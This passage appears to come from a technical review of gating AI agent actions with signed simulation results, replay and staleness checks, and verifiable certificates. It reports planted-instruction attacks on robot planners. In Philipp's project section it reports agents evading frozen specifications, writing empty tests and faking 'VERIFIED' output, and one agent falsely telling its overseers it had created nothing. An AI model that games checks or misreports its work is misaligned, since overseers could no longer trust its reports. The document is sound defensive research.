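| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

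The system adds about 2.7 ms to the smallest workload, of which the gateway's decision takes 1.1 ms and the recorder 0.8 ms. The added time stays roughly constant, so it is a smaller percentage of the larger workloads. The 4.4% figure is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the parallel workload extend nearly 4 ms either side of each time, which is more than the 2.7 ms difference between the two times. A more complicated policy would make the gateway slower.

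A typical record of eight events takes up about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, so 10,000 runs a day produce about 330 megabytes a month. According to the paper's storage table, these figures exclude the captured inputs, which could make the total 10 to 100 times larger for an agent that reads long documents.

Rhodes and Kang also tested the validator against two kinds of attack, with 10,000 trials of each. In one, they replaced, reordered or deleted events. In the other, the executor wrote data without a valid gateway decision. The validator rejected every attacked record and accepted every unmodified one. They say this confirms the mechanism but does not prove security, since each attack broke a hash link or lacked a decision that the validator checks for. The unauthorised writes also appeared in the record, so the trials did not cover an agent that uses a leaked password and leaves no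 event.

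## Genuine results that are reused or out of date

A record can have a valid signature, come from the right simulator and contain accurate figures, yet still be the wrong evidence for the action the agent is requesting. *Replay* means using the same record twice. *Transfer* means using it for a different agent, machine or action from the one simulated. *Drift* means the world has changed since the simulation, so a correct result no longer holds. Replay and transfer require a person or faulty program to present the record where it does not belong, whereas drift can happen even when everyone behaves properly.

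### Replay

In the invented pump example, replaying a pass for "set P1 to 5.5 bar" has no effect if the pump is already at 5.5, but it does harm if an operator has since turned the pump down to 4.0 because of a leak. Replaying a pass for "raise P1 by 1.5 bar" would also do harm, because sending that command twice takes the pump from 4.0 to 7.0.

The record's one-time number prevents this kind of reuse only while the gate's memory of used numbers is intact. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), who describe a permission system for robots called *AuthGuard-R*, point out that if a crash returns this memory to an earlier state, old permissions become valid again. They suggest stable storage, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted checkpoint on another machine. The gate can delete a number once the pass that contains it has expired, so the memory need not grow forever.

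An agent might also send one record to two gates at the same moment, and the number could appear unused to both. To prevent this, the gates must share a store that checks the number and marks it as used in one indivisible step. EffectMatch, the system described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), claims each approval this way before the first step that has any effect, so a retry or a competing program cannot reuse the approval.

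The drawback appears when something goes wrong after the claim. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown. If the executor sends the command and gets no reply, the pass has been used, but the pump may or may not have changed. The site then has to read the actual pressure and run a new simulation from that reading.

### Transfer

The description of the action may have to name more than the pump to keep a pass from being used elsewhere. Suppose a water company has two sites, each with a pump called P1, and one simulation service for both. A pass for the site with new pipes would also work at the site with old ones unless the record named the site. The gate must compare that name with an identity it holds itself. Chepuri and Srivastava apply the same rule to robots. An attacker can rewrite a name sent over the network, so they would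 tie the robot's identity to a device certificate or a security chip. They also recommend binding a permission to the robot's capabilities, because a small service robot and an industrial arm may both accept the same "move object" command.

Transfer of a result between agents is harder to detect when the agents are copies of the same program, because their digests are identical. The gate can tell the copies apart if each one signs its requests with its own key and the result record identifies the key of the copy that requested the simulation.

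### Drift

The stale pass in the pump example is a case of drift. Suppose the pressure peaked at 7.6 bar in yesterday's simulation, when the relief line was open. With the line now shut, the same change would raise the peak to 9.1 bar. Everything in yesterday's record is still true, including that the line was open when the simulation began.

Computer security has long called this problem the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of it in agents built on language models. It uses 66 realistic tasks in which an agent checks something, such as a file, and acts on it later. The study tested three defences: rewriting the agent's prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that no gap separates the check from the action. Together, they reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' executed runs only from 12%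 to 8%. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the same fault in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

The change may come from another properly approved action. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of the 10 credits it is allowed. Two requests for one credit each arrive together. The system checks each request against the 9 credits already spent and allows both, so the total reaches 11. At the pump site, two pumps could each have a genuine pass from a simulation in which the other pump stayed as it was.

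#### Expiry

The simplest remedy is an age limit. The gate accepts a pass only if

*t*(now) − *t*(state) ≤ *A*,

where *t*(state) is the time when the simulator read the plant's condition and *A* is the maximum age. Measuring from the time of signing is a mistake if the simulation is slow, because a run that takes an hour ends with a fresh signature on an hour-old starting state.

With a five-minute limit, the gate refuses a pass from yesterday. But suppose the simulator reads the relief line as open at 09:00, an operator shuts it at 09:02, and the agent presents its pass at 09:03. The gate accepts the pass because it is only three minutes old. A shorter limit makes this less likely, but it cannot be shorter than the time it takes to simulate, sign and deliver the result, and a valve can close in that time.

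#### Comparing the state

The starting-state digest covers this case. The gate reads the current valve positions from the control system, without going through the agent. It refuses the pass at 09:03 because the digests differ, even though the pass has not expired.

A version number can do the same job as a digest. The control system adds one to a counter whenever somebody moves a valve, and the gate rejects any pass that contains an old number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses such numbers to reject permissions after somebody withdraws an approval or the target's state changes. This guarantee depends on accurate information about the current state. At the pump site, turning a valve by hand would not change the counter if the valve had no sensor. The gate would also reject passes after irrelevant changes, such as a valve moving in a separate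 part of the network. *Matoi* (2026) tries to avoid this waste by reusing an earlier analysis of an action's consequences where it still applies. Matoi does not act automatically if evidence about what the analysis depended on is missing.

Sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so they need a tolerance rather than an exact match. Rounding them before hashing doesn't remove this need, because 4.04 and 4.06 bar are almost the same pressure but round to 4.0 and 4.1. The size of the tolerance should depend on how close the simulated peak came to the limit.

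Suppose the site's engineers have established that, with the valves unchanged, each extra bar of starting pressure raises the peak by at most *K* bar. If the simulation started at *x* and peaked at *p*, and the pressure is now *y*, the new peak cannot exceed

*p* + *K* × |*y* − *x*|.

The gate may accept the pass if yesterday's peak plus *K* times the difference in starting pressure is at most 8.0 bar. With *K* = 2 and a peak of 7.6 bar, the margin is 0.4 bar, so the starting pressure may differ by up to 0.2 bar in either direction. With a peak of 7.9 bar, it may differ by only 0.05 bar. Valve positions must match exactly, because shutting the relief line raises the peak by 1.5 bar at once.

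Permissions require a similar choice of what must match. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) requires the action and fields such as the person, the policy and the scope of delegation to match exactly. It ignores internal identifiers that a program may regenerate without changing what anyone is allowed to do.

#### Locks and conditional commands

Even if the gate compares the state carefully, the relief line may close between that comparison and the executor's command. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this kind of failure with live models and a protected file. One session read the file and queued a change for approval. A second session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. The first session's approval then came through, and nobody had withdrawn it. The program that carried out the change rechecked the person,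 the file path, the type of operation and the version of the permissions, but not the version of the file, so it overwrote the newer text. The demonstration was a single run, so it shows that the fault exists but not how often it would occur.

One way to close the gap is to lock the state. In the pump example, the control system could refuse to move the relief valve from the start of the simulation until the pump has changed. For the two requests that share a budget, the system could reserve the credit before approving the request, so that the second check counts 10 credits as committed. But a lock delays other work, and a program that crashes may never release it. The site also cannot lock the town's demand for water. Operators may need to shut the relief line in an emergency, so they must be able to break the lock, and breaking it should cancel the pass.

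The other way is to make the condition part of the command. The executor sends "set P1 to 5.5 bar if the relief line is open", and the pump's controller checks the valve and changes the pressure in one indivisible step. For the protected file, the command would be "save this change if the file is still at the version I read". *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* concludes that only a comparison inside such a step closes the gap between the check and the action. The condition must be sent with the command because, as *Matoi* notes, withdrawing a permission locally cannot recall a request that has already gone out.

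This works only if the receiving system supports conditional commands and the condition covers everything that matters. Even then, the relief line may close ten minutes after the pump reaches 5.5 bar. The simulation passed on the assumption that the line would stay open for as long as the pump runs at the higher pressure, so the controller should keep checking the valve and reduce the pressure if it closes.

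### Wallets that simulate a transaction before the user signs

Thieves have used this gap to steal from users of cryptocurrency wallets, which are programs that hold the private keys to users' money. Many websites ask users to sign a transaction that calls a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. Few people can tell from the code what the transaction will do, so the wallet simulates it and shows the expected change in the user's balance. The user acts as the gate and signs if the result looks good.

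Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, the first report of the best-known theft, describes a fraudulent site that offered a free payment through a "Claim" button. The wallet's simulation showed the victim receiving a tiny amount of ether, Ethereum's currency. The attackers then changed the state of their contract. The victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895.

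Scam Sniffer's report is undated, but CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January* lists the theft among the losses of January 2025. It puts the month's losses from simulation spoofing at $471,000, so this one victim accounts for nearly all of them. The method caused less than 5% of the month's phishing losses. SC Media's *transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* gives a similar value for the theft, about $460,000. Both outlets rely on Scam Sniffer, which makes wallet security software, so they do not confirm the amount independently.

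Scam Sniffer recommended that wallets repeat the simulation before critical operations, show how old the result is, and warn users when it is out of date. A fresh simulation just before signing would probably have exposed the January theft, because the attackers had changed the contract half a minute earlier. Blockaid's *Dissecting TOCTOU Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier theft on another blockchain, Solana, that no simulation before signing could have exposed, because the attacker switched on the harmful behaviour only after the user had signed. The attacker submitted the signed transaction seven blocks later, a matter of seconds, and the user lost about $3,000.

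The stronger defence is to check the outcome inside the transaction. Blockaid, a security company, describes a Solana tool called Lighthouse that adds an instruction to make the transaction fail if the final state differs from what the simulation predicted. The extra instruction can push a transaction over Solana's size limit. Blockaid also says that most wallet thefts on Solana use other methods.

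MetaMask, a widely used wallet, now offers something similar on Ethereum and 14 other networks. According to MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?*, its browser extension enforces the simulated result by default when a user with a "smart account" deals with an untrusted contract. If the real outcome differs, the blockchain undoes the transaction and the user loses only the network fee, which is higher than usual because of the extra check. Comparing outcomes also defeats "red pill" contracts, which behave harmlessly when they detect that they are running in a simulator. An expiry time or a comparison of starting states would not stop these contracts, because nothing has changed since the simulation.

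MetaMask says the real outcome is guaranteed to match the preview, but what an account can check is limited. *EIP-7906*, a forum thread opened by alex-forshtat-tbk about a proposed change to Ethereum, explains that an account can confirm that its token balances are as expected, but apparently not that nobody has gained permission to withdraw tokens later. The proposal itself, also titled *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) and still a draft, would let a transaction end with a read-only check of every net change to balances, stored data, code and account counters, apart from some rare deletions of stored data. If the check failed, Ethereum would discard the changes but keep the fee, since attackers could otherwise make the network do work for nothing.

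Exact matching can also fail for honest transactions. Another participant in the thread, jlm, notes that a currency trade may take a different route through several exchanges if prices move between signing and execution. The transaction then changes different stored data, even though the user gets what was promised. Instead, jlm would compare what the user gives and receives, within a tolerance the user has set. alex-forshtat-tbk agrees that tolerances are needed but warns against relying only on the events that contracts emit, because a contract can change important data without emitting an event.

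In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of AI agents that make blockchain transactions, Algithami (2026) warns that a manipulated agent could empty a wallet before anyone could intervene. Nobody can reverse a transaction once it is final. Pending transactions are often public, so an attacker can see what an agent is about to do and change the conditions first.

### AuthGuard-R: signed missions for robots

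Until that point, a blockchain can discard a transaction whose outcome is wrong. A machine cannot undo a burst pipe or a medicine given to the wrong patient, so it has to check the conditions before each movement. AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, makes these checks for robots controlled by language models. Its signed document is an operator's permission rather than a simulation result, but it can be replayed, transferred or go out of date in the same ways.

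The operator's request becomes a structured *mission*, which specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits such as speed, conditions on the robot's state, an expiry time and a one-time number. The operator confirms and signs it. In one example, a hospital robot's mission is to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a notice that redirects all deliveries to Station 103, and the language model changes the plan. The new route is safe, but the gate blocks it because only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

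For every action, the authorisation gate checks the signature and expiry time, looks up the mission in a registry, compares the robot's identity, and tests whether the mission allows that action in the current state. Once a mission is finished, the registry marks it as used and the gate rejects it. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if the action passes both gates. The system therefore does not have to rely on a mission signed an hour ago as evidence that conditions are safe now.

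Chepuri and Srivastava prove that a replayed mission, or one presented to the wrong robot, cannot be accepted. The proofs assume that the registry never loses its records and that the robot's own identity is correct, so the rules are sufficient if the site can meet those conditions. The proof that every action is both authorised and safe also assumes that the robot acts in exactly the state the gates checked, so it does not cover a door that closes between the check and the movement.

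In the main experiment, planted instructions tried to make two language models depart from their missions in 240 trials.

| Model planning the actions | Trials | Broke the mission | Refused by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 | 86 |

The models differed greatly, but the gate refused all 109 unauthorised actions. These trials tested changed destinations, objects, areas and limits, but not reused missions. Replay and transfer to another robot appeared only in a separate set of 11 hand-built attacks, with one attack of each kind, so the evidence on them is thin. The two gates together refused all 11 attacks and accepted seven legitimate actions. The safety gate alone allowed all 11 attacks because the researchers had designed them to be physically safe. The system has not yet run on a robot or in a full simulator, where the state would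 change between actions.

In one early failure, the gate allowed the robot to make an unintended return to base. The robot was supposed to return only if its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. After Chepuri and Srivastava added it, the gate refused the same action. A gate can respond to changed conditions only if somebody has specified which conditions matter and the sensors are accurate. If the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

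Refusing every action that lacks a current permission can be dangerous, for instance if the network fails while a robot is moving. AuthGuard-R therefore allows a few emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. The pump's controller would need a similar standing permission to reduce the pressure from 5.5 bar if the relief line closed, because waiting for a new simulation would leave the pipes above their limit.

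## Checking the result itself instead of trusting its signer

Even when a record is fresh and matches the request, the gate relies on the signer to report the correct peak pressure. In the invented pump example, an intruder who controls the simulator can sign a peak of 7.1 bar instead of 9.1, and the gate will allow the action. Running the simulator in a TEE makes the intrusion harder, but the gate then depends on the chip and its manufacturer.

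Instead of trusting the signer, someone can check the result by running the simulation again. The simulator can also provide a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes the result quick to check. Or it can produce a succinct cryptographic proof, a short piece of data that lets a verifier check that a calculation meets a stated condition without repeating the calculation.

### Running the simulation again

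If the pump simulation takes only a few seconds, the gate can run its own copy and act on that answer without needing the signed result. If a full rerun is too slow, the gate might rerun one of the four demand scenarios, picked at random after the record arrives, and compare its answer with the signed one. An auditor might also do this for a sample of last month's passes. Either check can miss a forgery. If an intruder has falsified only the night result, rerunning one scenario out of four misses it three times in four.

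The signed record identifies the simulator, the limits file, the scenarios and the starting state by their digests. An auditor can't turn a digest back into a file, so the site has to keep the files too. An exact replay can also depend on the hardware. *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025) defines a program as bitwise-reproducible if its output is always identical, bit for bit, given the same inputs, random seeds and hardware, including the number and configuration of GPUs. The site therefore has to record the hardware and, in practice, the compiler, its settings and the version of every library. A replay that starts partway through also needs the exact state of the random number generator at that point. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which reruns parts of AI training jobs, restores that state along with complete checkpoints. It reproduced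 results exactly in the matching environments its developers tested.

#### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most simulation values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

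A program running on a single processor core adds numbers in the same order every time, but a parallel program divides the sum among many threads, and the order depends on which thread finishes first. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different answers, which agreed to 15 significant digits. When they fixed the order of addition, all ten answers were the same.

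A difference in the 15th digit of a pressure doesn't matter by itself, but small differences can grow when a simulation feeds each result into the next step. Shanmugavelu and colleagues cite work on a massively parallel supercomputer in which the errors of an iterative solver could approach or exceed 20% after six or seven iterations. They also found that the variation between runs does not always follow a bell curve, so a site can't safely assume one when deciding how much difference to accept.

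Developers can remove the differences by rewriting the simulator. *HTMPC* (2024), a program for simulating fluids, can replace floating-point sums with fixed-point ones, which give the same total in any order. Its results then repeat exactly however the work is divided, as long as the processor architecture, compiler and compiler settings stay the same. *NORI* (2026), which simulates dark matter, gives identical results, bit for bit, on ordinary processors and GPUs. Its developers fixed the order of every operation, made both kinds of processor round in the same way and turned off compiler optimisations that rearrange arithmetic. A site that buys its simulator from a supplier usually can't make these changes, so it has to accept results that are close but not identical.

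#### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose an auditor accepts any reported peak within 0.05 bar of the rerun. A report of 7.1 bar fails if the rerun gives 9.1. But if the rerun gives 8.03 bar, an intruder can report 7.99, which is within the tolerance and under the 8 bar limit. The site can prevent this by subtracting the tolerance from the limit and allowing only reported peaks of 7.95 bar or less.

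Small errors can also add up if the auditor checks a long simulation in pieces. With 1,000 time steps and a tolerance of 0.001 bar at each, an intruder could move the final pressure by as much as 1 bar without failing any comparison. *ReplayAudit* requires exact equality for this reason. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) similarly argues that statistical checks can limit, but not eliminate, the extra computation or messages that AI companies might hide in rounding errors.

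*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker can gain from a tolerance when the calculation is a neural network. In its system, a provider publishes a commitment to its answer, and anyone may rerun the network and challenge the answer within a set period. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and checking that operation settles the dispute. When the tolerance was the largest rounding error that the arithmetic standard permits, attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded up to 2.4% of the time. Tolerances based on the errors of real GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models of this type, and none of the researchers' attacks succeeded against them.

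The system adds only 0.3% to the provider's response time on that model. However, a challenger needs about as much computing power as the provider, and a false answer stands if nobody challenges it. Applying the tighter tolerances to a disputed operation also requires a committee with an honest majority. The pump gate would have to wait until the challenge period ends, because otherwise a pipe could burst before a challenge succeeds.

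### Recomputing only the verdict

A check takes less computation if it repeats only the decision based on the simulation, not the simulation itself, as the pump gate does when it compares the recorded peak with its own limit. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a standard format for this. It is an individual Internet-Draft dated 12 June 2026, so it is one person's work in progress, not an adopted standard. It expires on 14 December 2026 unless Krausz renews it.

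The draft deals with factual claims that an agent is about to act on. A verifier signs a receipt that records whether the evidence supports the claim, how confident the verifier is on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the claim held up under adversarial testing. The receipt also gives the outcome, "act" or "halt", and the digest of the published rules that determine the outcome from those three inputs. The receiving system fetches the rules, checks their digest and works out the outcome itself. It halts if its outcome differs from the signed one or if anything is missing or unreadable. Under the draft's reference rules, the outcome is "act" only if the claim is supported, reaches the confidence threshold and has passed adversarial testing, so an untested claim results in "halt".

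Nobody may change a set of rules after publication, and new rules get a new identifier. If the pump site lowered its limit to 7.5 bar next year, its auditors could therefore still check whether an old pass complied with the 8.0 bar limit in force at the time.

The receiving system avoids trusting the issuer's software only in the last step, although Krausz writes that it never trusts that software. The issuer still supplies the finding of support and the confidence score. If it signs a score of 0.95 when its software computed 0.60, the receiving system's recomputation will still match the receipt. The draft would make issuers publish the data and scoring method behind their confidence scores, so that others can sample receipts and look for inflated scores. Such sampling might eventually expose a dishonest issuer, but only after the agent has acted.

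### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some calculations give answers that anyone can check with much less work than it took to find them. For example, a pump simulator has to solve many equations at once to find the steady flow in every pipe of a water network and the pressure at every junction. The gate can check these numbers in a single pass through the network, because the flow into each junction must equal the flow out plus what customers draw there, and the pressure lost along each pipe must match the loss that its flow would cause. The gate needs correct data about the pipes and a small tolerance for rounding, but the check works even if the simulator can't be trusted.

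A randomised test can check a matrix product with less computation than ordinary multiplication. Suppose someone claims that *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. The verifier picks a random vector *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. This takes roughly *n*² steps for each vector, whereas ordinary multiplication takes roughly *n*³. In exact arithmetic, a random vector reveals a wrong product with a probability of at least one half, so *k* independent vectors all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

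The verifier has to keep the vector *x* secret until it has the result. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a forger knows that *x* will be (1, 1), the test checks only the total of each row, so the forger can change (19, 22) to (20, 21) and still pass, because both rows add up to 41. If the verifier uses (1, 2) instead, the correct row gives 63 and the forged one gives 62, so the forgery fails.

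Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, demonstrated this weakness on GPUs. They wanted outsiders to be able to repeat the test offline, so their records contained the seed that generates the random vectors. Knowing the seed, they corrupted a product by 50% of its overall size, and it still passed. They then put the same corruption on four identical devices, which agreed with one another, so comparing devices did not expose it. The forgery failed once they derived the vectors from a hash of the claimed product, because any change to the product then changes the vectors. A forger can still try many false products in private, so the verifier should use enough vectors to make it infeasible to find one that passes by chance. Keeping the vectors secret does not help detect errors smaller than the rounding tolerance. On one GPU, these could amount to 0.1% of the output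 with 16-bit numbers and 0.5% with 8-bit numbers.

### A certificate that no solution exists

Some safety checks test whether a bad outcome is possible at all. At the pump site, the question might be whether any permitted combination of valve positions leaves the pump without an outlet. A program called a solver can search for such a combination. If it finds one, it can display it for anyone to check. If it reports that none exists, it has no example to display, so a false report, whether mistaken or deliberate, looks the same as a correct one.

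The solver can instead supply a refutation, a list of steps showing that the conditions contradict one another. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a paper from November 2026, gives a small example with two statements, *x* and *y*, each of which is either true or false. There are four conditions, known as clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

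The refutation adds two lines, each with a note of the earlier lines it uses:

5. *x* (from 1 and 2). Suppose *x* is false. Clause 1 then requires *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So *x* must be true.
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4). Line 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then requires *y* to be true, and clause 4 is false.

The checker looks up the lines named in each note, in order, and never has to search. Two statements have only four combinations of true and false to try, but 100 statements have more than 10³⁰. A refutation can be very long (the largest that Philipp tested took up 4.6 gigabytes), but the checker can still be simple enough that people can prove mathematically that it never accepts a false refutation.

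Such a proof is useful because ordinary checkers have faults. Philipp found that a checker called drat-trim read the number −010 as −8, since a leading zero marks base 8 in some programming languages. It therefore accepted a refutation of two compatible conditions, one on statement 8 and one on statement 10. A solver called Sundance included a condition that the user had withdrawn, and so gave a valid refutation of the wrong problem. A certificate can be misapplied in the same way as a signed pass, so the checker must read the original question itself.

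#### Checkers written by AI agents

AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs in Philipp's project. He assumed that any of them might make mistakes or cheat to get a passing verdict. A human reviewed each specification of what a correct checker must do, and the system then froze it so that the agents writing the checker could not weaken it. For most kinds of certificate, separate agents built two checkers, a reference version and a faster one in the programming language Rust, and proved them correct with different tools. An agent's own test results did not count as evidence, and a different agent reran every test from a clean copy before the project accepted the work.

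Verus, the tool that verified the fast checkers, relies on a solver called z3, which has had many bugs. To avoid trusting z3, the agents modified it to write a certificate whenever it reported that no solution exists. Verus sent 3,726 queries to z3 while verifying 20 packages of code, and the project certified every answer. Two checkers approved 3,710 of the answers, and a single separate checker approved the other 16, which involved binary arithmetic. Certification took about 22 minutes on one laptop, compared with 23 minutes for the original verification. The 20 packages were the three fast checkers and 17 of the project's own examples, so this result does not predict how many queries from other people's programs could be certified. If a query uses features the checkers do not support, they report it as not certified.

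The project then attacked its own defences with prepared faults.

| Prepared attack | Attempts | Got through at first |
|---|---|---|
| False refutation | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the translation from program to solver query | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| False verdict in the code that prints the result | 3 | 3 |

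The verified checkers stopped every attack on them, and all six leaks were in the surrounding tools and procedures. The system blocked changes to a frozen specification through an agent's editor but allowed them through ordinary shell commands. The scanner for hidden instructions ignored some file types and missed an instruction split across two lines. Nothing detected empty tests. No rule required agents to run the validator that caught all 39 translation faults, and they had run it only because their instructions included it. The last leak concerned the printed verdict.

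In an earlier test, Philipp had found a fault in how the checkers reported their verdicts. A deliberately altered checker, with its two exit calls swapped, printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. It still passed formal verification because the proof covered the checking but not the reporting of the verdict. The agents extended the proof to the exit calls, and the altered version then failed verification. One of the prepared attacks got round the new proof by changing the code inside the exit function, which no proof covered. If a particular environment variable was set, the program printed "VERIFIED" for a rejected certificate but still returned the exit code for failure. A gate that searched the output for the word would have allowed the action, although one that checked the exit code would have refused it. A later variant falsified both the printed word and the exit code.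 The system now freezes every file that contains output code.

An agent told to deceive the project's tests devised the original version of this attack, then claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp takes this as another reason to inspect the code directly rather than rely on what an agent reports.

After repairs, the defences stopped every prepared attack, but the agents knew what those attacks were when they wrote the repairs. The guards also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that found an unguarded route could change both a protected file and the hash that protects it. Nearly all the agents used the same model and may share its blind spots. The project still has to trust its proof tools, compilers, some of the programs that read input, and the human review of the specifications.

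### Turning a policy into arithmetic

A succinct proof is much shorter than a certificate like the refutation above, which shows every step, and it can keep some of the data private. Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, from June 2026, proposes that an agent attach such a proof to an action to show that it complies with a policy. The policy first has to be translated into arithmetic, because these proof systems work with polynomial equations.

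In Gabbay's translation, zero means true and any positive number means false:

| Policy | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| *a* equals *b* | (*a* − *b*)² |
| *P* and *Q* | *P* + *Q* |
| *P* or *Q* | *P* × *Q* |
| Every number in a list is below a limit | 0 if so, 1 if not |

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so addition works as "and". A product is zero if at least one factor is zero, so multiplication works as "or". Equality terms are squared so that they can't be negative. Without the square, an error of −1 in one part of the policy could cancel an error of +1 in another, and the policy would count as true despite the violation.

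Suppose the pump site's policy says that the new pressure must be 4.5 or 5.5 bar, that the relief line must be open, and that none of the four simulated peaks may exceed 8.0 bar. The translation uses whole numbers, so the pressures are in tenths of a bar, with each peak rounded up. Let *t* be the new pressure, let *r* be 1 if the line is open and 0 if it is shut, and let *L* be 0 if all four peaks are below 81 and 1 otherwise. The policy becomes

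(*t* − 45)² × (*t* − 55)² + (*r* − 1)² + *L*.

For the request to go to 5.5 bar with the line shut, *t* is 55, *r* is 0 and the peaks are 72, 75, 73 and 91. The formula gives 100 × 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the action breaks the policy. When the line is open and the highest peak is 76, the formula gives 0, so the action complies.

The certificate contains the action, the public data, the proof, and identifiers for the policy and the proof system's settings. The gate checks the proof with a key the site approved in advance. But the formula doesn't constrain where the peaks come from. The gate can read *t* from the command and *r* from the control system, but if an intruder supplies a peak of 71 in place of 91, the proof will correctly show that 71 is below the limit. To prevent this, the proof must also cover the simulation.

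Gabbay uses a small calculation, 2² = 4, to show how that could work. The evidence is a table with entries for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each entry after the first points to the one it follows from. The formula comes to zero only if every link is correct, so even a correct answer fails the check if its supporting entries are missing. A simulation could in principle use the same structure, with each time step pointing to the previous one.

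The difficulty is the amount of computation that proofs require. According to *Game of Coding* (2026), producing a proof can take more work than the computation itself, even for a moderately sized computation, and floating-point arithmetic is hard to express in the form that proof systems need. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proof systems for neural networks were still orders of magnitude too slow for realistic floating-point models. Gabbay gives no timings and leaves benchmarking the proofs to future work.

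A proof would achieve little for the pump policy alone, because the gate can compare four numbers with a limit itself. A succinct proof becomes worthwhile when the simulation is too long for the gate to repeat, or when its owner won't reveal the data. A contractor might want to show that a design meets the limit without disclosing its network map. Both cases require a proof of the simulation itself, which is the part that takes the most computation. The gate would still have to trust the program that translates the policy and the way the site chose the proof system's settings.

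### A trusted verifier that tests every proposed step

All these methods start with a result from somebody else. In another design, the agent submits only a plan, and a verifier that the site trusts produces the verdict. In June 2026, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested such a design on simulated energy systems in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*.

A conventional solver finds a safe, low-cost action at each step, but it is slow. An untrusted source, such as a language model, proposes several steps at once. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first step that would break a constraint. A separate test then shortens the plan if it would cost too much more than the solver's. The controller carries out the longest part that passes both tests. If nothing passes, it asks the solver for one action, which the verifier also checks.

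Suppose the agent in the pump example proposes raising the pressure to 4.5, 5.0 and then 5.5 bar, and the verifier's own simulation gives peaks of 7.5, 8.3 and 9.1 bar. The controller raises the pressure to 4.5 bar and discards the rest of the plan. The agent cannot forge a PASS because it never delivers a verdict.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every action the controller carries out satisfies the constraints, whatever the untrusted source proposes. The proof assumes that the verifier is correct and that the solver can always supply a safe action. In a household battery task, the language model Gemma-4-12B broke a constraint in 49 of 50 trials when it controlled the battery directly. With the verifier in place, none of the six models tested broke one. An adversary that knew every detail of the system also failed to break one. The verifier rejected all of its proposals and the solver made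 every decision, which took longer.

The design saves time when the model is cooperative. In a task of scheduling power stations over 48 steps, trials using plans from Qwen3-8B ran on average 2.96 times as fast as calling the solver at every step (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 4.31). Taken together, the 50 trials ran 2.02 times as fast. The schedules cost 2.1% more than the solver's.

The researchers estimate future costs with a trained neural network but keep it out of the safety test. An estimate that is usually close might put a peak of 8.05 bar at 7.98 and let it through. The safety test uses the exact constraints, so errors in the network's estimates lose the site money but don't affect the test. Those constraints come from a model of the equipment that both the verifier and the experiments used. Finding no violations therefore confirms that the software works as the proof predicts,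 but not that the model matches a real battery or power station. Carrying out several steps after one check also gives conditions time to change.

### Cost, coverage and remaining trust

| Method | Work for the verifier | Where it applies | What the gate still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | As much as the original run | Any check whose files the site has kept | The simulator program and its inputs |
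| Rerun after a challenge | None unless somebody objects | Calculations with known rounding errors | Challengers, and a committee for close disputes |
| Recomputed verdict | Very little | Decisions that follow fixed rules | The signer's measurements |
| Certificate | Often much less than finding the answer | Problems with a known form of certificate | The checker and its reading of the question |
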